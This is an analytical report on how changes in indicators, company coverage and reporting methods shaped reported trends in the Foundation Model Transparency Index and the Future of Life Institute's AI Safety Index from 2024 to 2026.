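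The new indicators answer part of the objection. Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful. The 2025 list also gives more credit for material that outsiders can work with, with three indicators on reproducing evaluations, one on whether the developer releases code to train and run the model, and one on whether outsiders could reassemble the training data. To earn the point for training data, a company has to list all the public data and all the data that anyone can obtain from third parties, and explain how to find each. These conditions come from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. IBM was the only company to earn the point for code, although five of the 13 had released the weights of their flagship models.

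Some other new criteria are further from an open developer's idea of transparency. The old indicator on direct access to training data required that outsiders could get the data without the developer restricting access. IBM scored zero on it in 2024. The 2025 version requires only that one named, financially independent organisation has direct access. IBM earned the point because an auditing firm, Schellman, examined the data for a certification. IBM says it does not distribute the data to the public. An audit may be valuable, but it does not let outside researchers inspect the data.

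Commercial use remains a large part of the index, with twelve indicators covering usage data and impact, including the number of monthly users, the largest business customers and the largest government contracts. A research group with no customers would struggle with most of them, unless it could earn credit for saying that it doesn't have the information. The 2025 edition avoids this problem by leaving out developers that are not companies because, Wan and colleagues write, their practices naturally differ from those of profit-seeking firms. That limit is reasonable for an index of companies, but it leaves untested whether the new criteria are fair to non-commercial open projects. In 2024, the top score went to a joint entry that included BigCode, a research collaboration.

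### The European template and the next edition

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Office has issued a template for this summary. Wan and colleagues aligned some of the new 2025 data indicators with the template's categories, which helps explain why the old question about data sources became separate questions about public, licensed, user and synthetic data.

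The alignment lets a company use the same work for its legal summary and its transparency report, and graders can look for the same categories in both. It also means that the law could raise scores on the index. The obligations took effect in August 2025, when the 2025 edition was already under way, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the effect to show from the 2026 edition onward.

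A rise of that kind would be easy to misread if the criteria changed again at the same time. Wan and colleagues already suggest that future indicators may cover copyright policy in more detail. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these developers encourages companies to publish a summary of that policy. Measuring the law's effect would require keeping the data indicators unchanged in the 2026 edition, or scoring the companies on both versions for a year.

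## Did disclosure fall between 2024 and 2025?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 17 points between May 2024 and December 2025, but this drop doesn't measure a fall in disclosure. Almost two-thirds of it comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The other 6 points come from comparing scores on two lists that share only nine unchanged indicators. Several companies did disclose less about their newest models than about earlier ones, most clearly about the computing power used in training.

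### How Stanford and the press reported the fall

In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Wan and colleagues write that the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated" and that the average score fell from 58 to 40. They also mention new indicators and newly scored companies, but don't say that either could have lowered the average. In the results, they list differences in indicators, companies, reporting methods and flagship models as possible sources of the decline. They then control for the change in companies by comparing only those with scores in both years.

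Later accounts gave this caveat less prominence. On the project's website, Stanford CRFM lists "Companies score worse this year" as the first finding and explains the new criteria elsewhere on the page. It also notes that the average is still 4 points above the 2023 level and that not all companies became less transparent.

Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), introduces the two averages with the words "With this change in criteria in mind". Readers learn that the criteria changed, but not whether the change raised or lowered scores, or by how much. The next paragraph attributes the new company rankings to "major changes in transparency practices" without repeating the caution. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) has the same text below a three-point summary that refers to "declining transparency" and omits the change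 in criteria.

Stanford HAI's AI Index Report 2026 lists "AI companies grew less transparent this year" among the main findings of its chapter on responsible AI, and supports it with the averages of 37, 58 and 40. Neither that finding nor the chapter's overview mentions that the third average is based on different criteria from the first two. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that the average dropped "across 100 indicators", which readers could reasonably take to mean the same 100 in both years.

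Most of these accounts also slightly overstate the fall. The 2025 average is 40.69, but the abstract and the news pages give it as 40 rather than 41. Subtracting 40 from 58 gives a fall of 18 points, but the unrounded fall is 17.2.

### Splitting the 17 points

Nine companies have a score in both editions. The table's 2024 scores for Amazon, Anthropic and Google are their 2025 scores plus the declines that Wan and colleagues report.

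| Company | May 2024 | December 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
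| Mean | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

The 2025 paper gives conflicting totals for two of these companies. Anthropic has 46 points in one place and 43 in another, and Meta has 31 and 28. Only the higher totals produce the published 13-company average of 40.69. The lower ones may be left over from an earlier round of scoring. Using them would increase the average fall across the nine companies from 6.1 points to 6.8.

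The smallest changes in the table may be only grading error. The two graders disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions in 2025, or about 11 per company, and on about 15 per company in 2024. If they had settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, a company's score would typically have moved by 2 or 3 points between editions from grading error alone. Amazon's fall of 2 points is therefore hard to tell from no change. The graders settled disagreements by discussion, so the real error is probably smaller, and it can't explain falls as large as those of Meta and Mistral.

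Applying the three-part split to the headline average gives:

−17.2 = −6.1 (matched companies) − 8.5 (entrants) − 2.6 (leavers)

The four new entrants account for half of the fall. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, for an average of 21.5. The five entries that left averaged 62.6 in 2024. They were Microsoft, Stability AI, Adept, Aleph Alpha and the joint entry from Hugging Face, BigCode and ServiceNow, which had the highest score that year. Microsoft declined to take part in 2025 and Stability AI did not reply. The 2025 rules excluded developers that are not companies and those without a new model that year, which may explain why the other three are missing.

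There is a good case for including the four entrants, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had become important developers and an average without them would describe the 2025 industry less well. Their low scores are evidence of how transparent the industry was in 2025, but they don't show whether any company disclosed less than before. If the team had also scored these four in 2024 and they had received the same low scores, the 2024 average would have been about 50 instead of 58.

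The size of the fall also depends on which matched companies one chooses.

| Companies compared | 2024 mean | 2025 mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| Nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Six companies in all three editions since 2023 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

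All four averages fell, by between 2 and 17 points. The six-company group fell the most of the three matched groups because it leaves out IBM and Writer, the only companies whose scores rose. The six companies averaged 35.8 in 2023, so by 2025 they had lost about 60% of their 2024 gain. Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 scores as a return to 2023 levels, which fits the headline average better than it fits these six companies.

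The companies' scores also moved further apart, so a single average describes the group less well than it did in 2024. The nine matched scores ranged from 41 to 75 in 2024 and from 18 to 95 in 2025. Their median fell from 55 to 41, more than twice as much as the mean, because IBM's very high score raises the mean but barely affects the median.

All these figures compare scores on the old criteria with scores on the new ones. The nine unchanged indicators can change a company's total by at most nine points. At least 28 of the 37 points Mistral lost, 20 of the 29 Meta lost and 22 of the 31 IBM gained must therefore come from indicators that the team added, removed or altered. Some of those points surely reflect what the companies did, since Meta published much less about Llama 4 than about Llama 2. But the totals don't show how much of the change came from the companies' actions and how much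 from the new questions.

### What writing a report is worth

In 2024 a company received a score only if it wrote a report. In 2025 seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports for six others. The seven averaged 54.1 points and the six averaged 25.0. If the team had kept the 2024 rule, the headline average would have fallen by less than 4 points, from 57.9 to 54.1, instead of by 17.

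Leaving out companies that refused to report probably inflated the 2024 average, so the smaller drop isn't necessarily the more accurate one. The 2025 method represents the industry better, but it makes the change since 2024 look like a collapse.

On about 33 of the 100 indicators, only companies that had written their own report earned a point. Twenty of those indicators concern the resources behind a model, such as its data and computing power. A company whose report the team wrote was unlikely to score on them unless it had already published the information for another reason.

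The companies that refused to write reports may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators on which a company can score only by having something public to show, such as open weights, a change log or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others 3.5, so the companies that refused were less open even where reporting should make no difference. Scaled up to 100 indicators, this gap would explain about 18 of the 29 points between the two groups' total scores, leaving about 11 to be explained by the report itself. Six indicators are too few for a firm estimate, and they may not be typical of the rest.

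Of the nine matched companies, only Anthropic and Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Together they account for 42 of the net 55 points the nine lost, so the average fall without them is only 1.9 points. The change of method probably had little effect on Anthropic's score, because its staff worked extensively with the team on the draft and it lost only 5 points. Mistral lost 37, including all 15 of its points for the resources behind its model. It had also replaced an open flagship model with a closed one, so the new criteria, the missing report and the switch to a closed model may all have contributed to its loss.

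The average fall of 1.9 points among the other seven companies is not a cleaner estimate of the trend, even though it holds the companies and the reporting method fixed. Five of the seven scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer offset most of the other five companies' losses. Without IBM, the average fall is 7.3 points. The new list also helped IBM and Writer. For example, four of Writer's points for the use of its model come from questions about usage data that the team did not ask in 2024.

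Companies could also raise their scores after seeing the first draft. On average they corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, so their first drafts must have averaged about 31 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, twice the drop in its score between the two editions. Of the six companies that wrote no report, Anthropic and DeepSeek commented on the team's draft and averaged 39 points, while the other four averaged 18. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much time its staff can spare for the index in a given summer.

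This also affects the comparison with 2023, when companies that contested their scores gained only 1.25 points on average. The team also searched more thoroughly in 2025, using an AI agent alongside its own researchers for the six companies without reports. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found more than the agent on 8. A search by people alone, like the one in 2023, probably missed some relevant documents. A company with the same disclosures might therefore have scored higher under the 2025 procedure than under the 2023 one. The 4-point rise in the average from 2023 to 2025 is weak evidence that companies disclosed more.

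### Computing power

Of all the topics, computing power comes closest to allowing a fair comparison between the two years. Wan and colleagues describe its indicators as largely the same, although the 2025 versions separate the final training run more clearly from earlier experiments. The average score on the topic fell from 51% in 2024 to 26% in 2025.

Part of that fall comes from three questions that are new or newly separate, on water use, computing for research and development, and how a company divides its computing power among teams. Companies earned only 7 of the 39 available points on these three. Both editions asked about the other six subjects. The topic scores and the paper's text are enough to work out which of the nine matched companies earned each point in 2025.

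| Subject | Matched companies that earned the point in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who provides the computing power | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Type and amount of hardware | AI21 Labs, IBM, Writer |
| Carbon emissions | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Amount of computing in training | IBM, Writer |
| Length of training | IBM, Writer |
| Energy used in training | IBM, Writer |

The nine companies earned 18 of 54 points, or 33%. Even without the new questions and the newly scored companies, the score on this topic is well below the 2024 figure of 51%. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 figure covers all 14 entries, including five that later left, and a slightly different set of questions. Also, IBM and Writer together earned 12 of the 18 points.

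In 2024, six companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training, and four disclosed their energy use. In 2025, only IBM and Writer, of the 13 companies, disclosed either. Stricter wording may explain some of the drop in disclosure of computing power. It is less likely to explain the drop for energy, because the team relaxed that rule and let companies earn the point by naming whoever holds the figure.

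A lost point doesn't always mean the public knows less. Meta told the index in 2024 that it had trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total chip-hours, 7.38 million, but not the number of chips, so it lost the hardware point. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, so a reader can estimate that they used around 5.2 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Meta earned no point for energy use, although it had published nearly everything needed for this rough figure.

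### Other information that companies stopped publishing

Wan and colleagues give 13 examples of companies disclosing less on a subject that both editions covered.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments), training compute, energy use and carbon emissions | None of these figures |
| Amazon | Notice to customers of new versions, and time to switch | A life-cycle stage for each model, but no versioning protocol |
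| Meta | Number of chips, instructions for data workers, training stages and their objectives, and prohibited model behaviour | Type of chip and total chip-hours only |
| Mistral | Open weights | Closed weights |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as compute provider, and how it detects and punishes misuse | No provider, and very little on enforcement |

The figures that AI21 Labs stopped disclosing are the best evidence of a real decline. In 2024 the company reported that training used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it again wrote its own report but gave no energy figure, and it did not earn the energy point even under the easier rule. OpenAI's failure to name its compute provider is equally clear evidence of a decline.

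Mistral's loss is real but has a different cause. Its 2024 model, Mistral 7B, had open weights and its 2025 model, Mistral Medium 3, does not, so the loss reflects the company's choice of which model to promote. All nine companies had a newer flagship in 2025, which complicates most of the other examples too. AI21's 2024 figures, for instance, were for Jurassic-2, while the figures missing in 2025 are for Jamba 1.6.

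The change in OpenAI's disclosures on enforcement partly reflects a change in the source document. In 2024 the company described automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans, drawing on the document it published about GPT-4's safety. For 2025, Wan and colleagues quote a passage from the corresponding document for o3, a newer model, that covers only the model's ability to refuse requests for images. OpenAI may have kept enforcing its rules just as before, but it said less about enforcement in connection with its flagship model.

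If each of the 13 examples lowered a company's score by one point, they account for 13 of the 102 points that the seven declining companies lost, or an average of 1.4 points across the nine matched companies. The loss on comparable indicators is probably larger, because these are examples and not a full count. Wan and colleagues also report that roughly half of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of training and their objectives in 2025, fewer than in earlier editions, and mention Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in discussing this. The criteria for these two indicators changed very little, so this decline is more convincing than most.

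However, the paper's examples are all losses, and it doesn't list gains. At least one company, AI21 Labs, gained the point for open weights that Mistral lost, by moving from a closed model, Jurassic-2, to an open one, Jamba. Without a full count of both gains and losses, the size of the net change on fixed criteria is unknown.

A score can also stay the same when disclosure declines. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPUs. In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, without separating the two kinds of Nvidia chip it had used. It earned the hardware point in both years.

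The index's finding that companies say least about their data and the effects of their models held even though the indicators, reporting method and companies changed. This finding does not depend on comparing average scores. Bommasani and colleagues named access to data and the effects of a model's use among the subjects on which most companies were opaque in both 2023 and 2024. In 2025, on a largely new list of indicators, companies earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data and 29% for the impact of their models, compared with 69% for topics such as release and acceptable use.

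### Refusals and missing documents

Stanford CRFM also reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Changes in scoring criteria cannot directly cause that fall, but the team contacted a different group of companies in 2025, including some, such as Apple, Adobe and Nvidia, that had less reason to take part. One company that refused did not consider itself an AI developer.

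The companies that took part in 2024 are a better guide. All nine matched companies wrote reports that year, and seven did so again in 2025. Microsoft and Stability AI wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the 11 earlier participants that the team either scored or named as not taking part, four stopped writing reports. The reason isn't always clear. One company told the team it was too busy, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic may have spent at least as much effort on the index as before, since its staff worked on the team's draft instead of writing a report.

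Some companies now state that they are withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged not disclosing information on 30 indicators, and Amazon on 33. Google argued that publishing training compute alongside details of the model's architecture could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. These statements confirm that roughly half of each company's zeros come from a decision not to disclose rather than from documents the graders missed. They are weaker evidence about the trend, because in earlier years companies often left such questions blank.

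The strongest evidence outside the scores is that companies published some documents late or not at all. Meta released a technical report with Llama 2, which Wan and colleagues used to list the behaviours that Meta disclosed in 2024. Stanford HAI notes that Meta released no such report for Llama 4. Google took so long to publish the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Two of the index's indicators, on evaluations of capabilities and of risks, require a company to publish the results when it releases the model. The definitions of the others set no such deadline, so a company can publish much of its documentation late and still earn points for it.

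## AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2025: indicators regrouped and replaced across three editions

The Future of Life Institute published three editions of the AI Safety Index in twelve months. The six companies graded in all three averaged 1.25 in December 2024, 1.57 in July 2025 and 1.74 in December 2025, on a scale where 1.0 is a D and 2.0 is a C. The institute cut the list of indicators from 42 to 33 for the second edition and revised it again, to 35, for the third.

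Changing one indicator on the transparency index can move a company's total by at most one point. The AI Safety Index has no such limit, because reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. A new indicator can have a large effect or none, and readers can't tell which from the published scores. The biggest rises in late 2025, however, came in domains whose indicators hardly changed.

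### The three editions side by side

| | First edition, December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 |
| Domains with the same name throughout | Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Governance & Accountability | Same | Same |
| Renamed domains | Existential Safety Strategy; Transparency & Communication | Existential Safety; Information Sharing | As in Summer |
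| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Zhipu AI, xAI, Meta | The same six and DeepSeek | The same seven and Alibaba Cloud |
| Panel | Bengio, Kasirzadeh, Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur, Russell | Bengio and Kasirzadeh leave, Hadfield-Menell joins (six) | Li and Zeng join (eight) |
| Company survey | Longer questionnaire | 34 questions, three of seven companies answer | Same questions, five of eight answer |
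| Scale | A+ (4.3) to F (0) | Same | Same |

The figures for the first edition come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a two-page summary. Zhipu AI appears as Z.ai from Winter 2025.

The Future of Life Institute dropped or merged at least nine of the original 42 indicators by the Summer 2025 edition, which has 33. It chose the 33 using five criteria, including that an indicator should reveal real differences between companies and favour their actions over their promises. The methodology chapter doesn't match the 33 indicators to the original 42, so readers can't tell from it which ones survived.

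The Future of Life Institute's own documents also give different indicator counts for Summer 2025. The full report lists 33, but its two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34. The institute writes in the Winter report that it used "32 out of 34 indicators" from Summer. In the printed lists, however, 31 of the 33 Summer indicators carried over, and four new ones brought the Winter total to 35.

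### How judgements become a grade

The grading sheets describe absolute standards for the letter grades, so that reviewers don't grade the companies against each other. The overall score is the unweighted average of six domain scores, each of which is the average of the reviewers' grades. In Summer 2025, for example, OpenAI scored 2.2 for risk assessment, 3.0 for current harms, 2.0 for safety frameworks, 0.67 for existential safety, 1.7 for governance and 3.0 for information sharing. These average 2.10, the published score.

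Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. In Winter 2025, information sharing had ten indicators and carried the same weight as existential safety, which had four. The Future of Life Institute therefore can't accidentally give a domain more weight by adding indicators to it, as can happen in the transparency index. Within a domain, though, the institute gave reviewers "full flexibility" over the weights. One Summer 2025 reviewer put more weight on how companies treat and govern risks than on how they identify them, reasoning that understanding a risk means little if nobody has the power to act on it.

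Suppose a company deserves a B on nine indicators in a domain and fails a new tenth. A reviewer who ignores the new indicator gives the company 3.0 in that domain. One who weighs all ten equally gives it 2.7, and one who thinks the new indicator matters as much as the other nine together gives it 1.5. Depending on the reviewer, the overall score falls by 0, 0.05 or 0.25. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the individual grades are confidential.

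Letter grades also make small score changes look larger, because the institute rounds down. Anthropic's Winter 2025 score of 2.67 earned a C+, 0.03 short of a B−. OpenAI moved up from a C to a C+ that winter with a score of 2.31, 0.01 above the C+ cutoff.

Some domain scores also depend on very few people, since not every reviewer grades every domain. In Summer 2025, Zhipu AI scored 0.35 for risk assessment, which is the average of one F and one D−. Four or six reviewers could also have produced that average, but three or five could not. If there were only two, either could have moved the score by half a point by changing a grade by one full letter. In the Winter edition, the institute set a minimum of three reviewers per domain.

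### What SaferAI's structure brought in

In Summer 2025 the institute rebuilt the Safety Frameworks domain, which grades the documents in which companies set out how they will handle extreme risks. It imported an assessment by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents by the standards of risk management. The domain has had the same four indicators since:

- Risk identification covers whether a company looks for risks systematically, for example by threat modelling.
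- Risk analysis and evaluation covers whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a response.
- Risk treatment covers containment, safeguards at deployment and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who owns each risk, who oversees the company independently and what it discloses.

The panel still gave the grades, and the institute attributes differences from SaferAI's own ratings to the reviewers' weightings.

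Grades in this domain rose for every company except Zhipu AI, which stayed at F. Anthropic went from D+ to C, OpenAI from D− to C, Google DeepMind from D− to D+, and xAI and Meta from F to D+. All five had published frameworks by then, though xAI's was a draft. The new documents and the new way of judging them arrived in the same edition, so the effects of the two changes on the grades can't be separated. Scoring the frameworks that existed in December 2024 under SaferAI's four headings would separate them.

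The four headings stayed the same between Summer and Winter, but SaferAI updated its own ratings in October 2025. In the Winter report, the institute also describes its use of SaferAI's work more narrowly, as a set of indicators, with the panel doing all the scoring. An index that borrows from another organisation can inherit that organisation's revisions even when its own list stays the same. The existential safety domain similarly depends on AI Lab Watch, whose tracker of companies' safety research the institute extended in Winter to cover newer papers and more companies.

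### What changed in Winter 2025

| Change | Indicator | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Red-teaming challenge for AI agents, run by the UK AI Security Institute on the Gray Swan Arena | Current Harms |
| Dropped | Security evaluation by Cisco | Current Harms |
| Added | Benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety | Current Harms |
| Added | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Information Sharing |
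| Added | Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul | Information Sharing |
| Added | Endorsement of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence | Information Sharing |
| Moved and redefined | Lobbying on AI safety regulations, now "policy engagement" | Governance & Accountability to Information Sharing |

The institute had a good reason to drop the two security tests, which were one-off exercises that nobody could repeat on newly released models. The Center for AI Safety ran the replacement benchmarks on the latest models, covering deception, overconfidence, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and misuse for bioweapons. This should make later editions easier to compare with Winter 2025, but the comparison with Summer is lost.

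The institute could not have applied all three new commitments earlier. Companies made the Seoul commitments in 2024, so reviewers could score them retroactively for Summer 2025. The EU Code was only just opening for signature when Summer grading ended, and the institute noted that its grades did not reflect OpenAI's promise to sign. There was not yet a statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

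The institute wrote that statement itself, so it now grades companies partly on whether they endorse its own position. It says openly that the statement is its own, and whether a company would accept such a ban is relevant to how seriously it takes the risk. But companies whose declared aim is superintelligence are unlikely to sign, and an indicator that nearly every company fails does little to distinguish between them. It can still lower every company's grade if reviewers give it weight, and the drop would look like a decline in information sharing.

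Scores in this domain did not generally fall. Anthropic kept its A− and OpenAI its B. Google DeepMind fell from B to C and Meta from D to D−, while Z.ai rose from D to C−. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement, which might have helped, but DeepSeek rose further, from F to C−.

Moving the lobbying indicator probably mattered more. In Summer 2025 the panel gave the indicator significant weight in governance grades, and the reviewers' comments show which companies gained and which lost.

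| Company | Reviewers' view of its lobbying, Summer 2025 | Governance, Summer | Governance, Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Credit for partly endorsing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill | A− | B− |
| xAI | Credit for its chief executive's support for SB 1047 | C− | D |
| OpenAI | Marked down for opposing regulation | C− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Marked down for opposing regulation | D | C− |
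| Meta | Marked down for opposing regulation | D− | D |

After the index removed lobbying from the governance domain, governance scores fell for both companies that lobbying had helped and rose for all three that it had hurt. By then, OpenAI had also become a public benefit corporation, which reviewers preferred to an ordinary for-profit company, and Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing policy. But Anthropic had shared details of its policy too, and although the institute listed this as an improvement in governance, Anthropic's governance score fell by at least 0.7 points in the same edition. The definition of the lobbying indicator also changed, from lobbying and advocacy that influence laws to a company's part in shaping AI safety laws through statements, consultations, testimony and coalitions.

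### Grades that rose while the list stood still

Seven companies have scores in both 2025 editions, and their average rose from 1.40 to 1.64.

| Domain | Change in the indicators | Average change for the seven companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | None, apart from one small renaming | +0.84 |
| Safety Frameworks | None | +0.51 |
| Current Harms | Two dropped, one added | −0.35 |
| The other three domains, on average | Three added, one moved | +0.15 |

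Risk assessment, which kept the same six indicators, accounts for more than half of the overall rise. Part of that increase reflects what companies did. xAI, for example, scored zero in Summer but had shared more about its evaluations by Winter. But Anthropic's score rose from 2.5 to 3.18 even though the institute recorded a deterioration on one of the six indicators. In Summer the panel had praised Anthropic as the only company to test on human participants whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's next round of assessment included no such trial.

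DeepSeek is a cleaner test because the Future of Life Institute assessed the same flagship model, R1, in both editions. DeepSeek's risk assessment score rose from 0 to 1.0, although the institute was still urging it in the Winter edition to publish "basic model evaluations". Its safety frameworks score rose from 0 to 0.55, although it had no published framework in either edition. The institute credits DeepSeek's staff with becoming more outspoken about extreme risks and the company with helping to set standards, but neither would explain the higher safety frameworks score.

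A change in the evidence sheets is a more likely explanation. In the Summer edition, the institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies, which work under state regulation and publish fewer voluntary policies. For the Winter edition, it added a structured section on Chinese law and standards to each relevant domain so that reviewers would judge Chinese companies within their own system. Yi Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also joined the panel. The scores of the two Chinese companies in both editions then rose the most, DeepSeek's by 0.65 and Z.ai's by 0.50. These two gains make up about two-thirds of the total for the seven companies. The five Western companies gained only 0.11 on average.

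The correction may well have made the Winter grades fairer. If so, the Summer grades were too low, and part of the rise came from removing an error. Zhipu AI's scores fit this explanation. It scored 1.11 in December 2024, 0.62 in July 2025 and 1.12 in December 2025, and it would be strange for a company's safety practices to worsen and recover like that within a year.

### Did OpenAI overtake Google DeepMind?

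The institute's second key finding in Summer 2025 was that OpenAI had taken second place from Google DeepMind. OpenAI trailed by 0.23 points in 2024 and led by 0.34 in Summer 2025. Its score rose by 0.78, more than any other company's.

OpenAI answered the survey that summer and Google DeepMind did not, which could have given OpenAI an advantage. The indicator for survey participation doesn't explain OpenAI's lead, because the two companies tied at 3.0 in information sharing, the domain that includes it. But survey answers also supplied evidence in other domains, on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Both companies answered the survey for the Winter edition, which partly tests whether those answers explain the lead. OpenAI still led in that edition, by a smaller margin of 0.23, even though the list of indicators had changed and OpenAI had lost its advantage in current harms.

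The 2025 ranking looks reasonably firm, but it is harder to say that OpenAI improved by 0.78 points in seven months, or that it overtook Google DeepMind by changing its practices. Between a third and just over half of the change in the gap between the two companies came from the current harms domain, where OpenAI rose from D+ to B and then fell to C− in the Winter edition. Across the six companies, roughly half of the overall rise from 2024 to Summer 2025 came from the domain that the institute renamed from Transparency & Communication to Information Sharing, where Anthropic went from D+ to A− and OpenAI from D− to B. Companies can publish a lot in seven months, but jumps of two full letters in a domain with a new name and a new list of indicators are poor evidence of a change in conduct.

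The reviewers did not think OpenAI had become safer. One wrote that its "focus on safety has decreased over the last year" and that it had lost most of its researchers in the area. The institute reported this as a drop to an F in existential safety. The staff losses were real, but the drop in the grade was small, from a D− in 2024, which means at least 0.7, to a score of 0.67 in Summer 2025. Google DeepMind got a D− with 0.77. If three reviewers graded the domain, as the decimals suggest, OpenAI would have had the same score if one of them had graded it a single step higher. In Winter, with the same four indicators, OpenAI rose to a D.

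### Did the leaders pull away?

The institute reported a widening gap between companies in Summer 2025 and again in Winter. In the Winter press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) described a "clear and growing divide" separating Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the rest. Whether the scores support this depends on which companies are compared.

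| Gap in overall score | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three and the average of xAI and Meta | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| Top three and the average of xAI, Meta and Zhipu AI | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| Top three and the average of those three and DeepSeek | not rated | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Third place and fourth place | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| First place and last place | 1.48 | 2.27 | 1.69 |

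The gap widened in Summer mostly because Zhipu AI's score fell, since the leaders' gap with xAI and Meta barely changed. In Winter, the gap with xAI and Meta grew by 0.2 points. The gap narrowed when DeepSeek is included, but a change in grading contributed more to DeepSeek's rise than to any other company's, so the narrowing is weak evidence against the claim.

The press release describes a gap in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The gap between the top three and the other four companies graded in both 2025 editions grew only in safety frameworks, from 1.1 to 1.4 points. It narrowed slightly in risk assessment and much more in information sharing, from 2.2 to about 1.4. The claim of a growing divide therefore holds for the American companies' overall scores, but not for two of the three domains that Cumming names.

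### Did current harms get worse?

Cumming also reports that scores for current harms fell considerably, "in no small part" because of recent incidents involving ChatGPT, and reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users. OpenAI's score fell by 1.23 points, more than any other company's. None of the domain's seven indicators explicitly covers psychological harm. Four are benchmarks, and the others cover watermarks, privacy and protection against fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. If the incidents lowered OpenAI's grade, as Cumming implies, reviewers were considering something outside the listed indicators.

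There is better evidence of a decline at Anthropic, on an indicator that the institute kept. In the Summer edition, the panel praised Anthropic as the only company that did not train on users' conversations by default. Anthropic reversed that policy in August 2025, and the institute says this contributed to the fall in the company's score from 2.8 to 2.43.

DeepSeek's score rose instead, from 0.85 to 1.67, although its model had not changed. In the Summer edition, its very high failure rate in adversarial testing had stood out, and the institute told it to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. The Winter edition dropped the two security tests. The new benchmarks also measure jailbreak resistance, but as one part of a broader set, so DeepSeek's worst result probably counted for less.

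### Who answered the survey

Five companies took part in the survey, more than in the previous edition. According to Cumming, these five leading companies took part "for the first time", but OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had already answered in Summer 2025, so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

New survey answers didn't reliably bring higher grades. Anthropic gained 0.03 points overall and Google DeepMind 0.32, while Meta gained 0.04 and DeepSeek 0.65 without answering the survey in either 2025 edition. Google DeepMind may have benefited most clearly in risk assessment, where its score rose from 1.8 to 2.68 with the same flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same six indicators. Its answers about outside testing before release gave reviewers something to grade, though they held it against the company that it pays its external evaluators, which weakens the evaluators' independence.

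## AI Safety Index, Summer 2026: a nearly stable list with two additions

The Future of Life Institute changed its list of indicators less for the fourth edition, in July 2026, than for any earlier edition. It kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. Its claim that it kept the indicators largely stable is therefore accurate.

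The scores changed more than the list did. The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 in Winter 2025 to 1.39 in Summer 2026. At least two-thirds of that drop came from the five domains whose lists did not change.

### How far two indicators can move a score

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so moving a company one grade step in one domain, such as from C to C+, changes its overall score by only 0.05 to 0.07.

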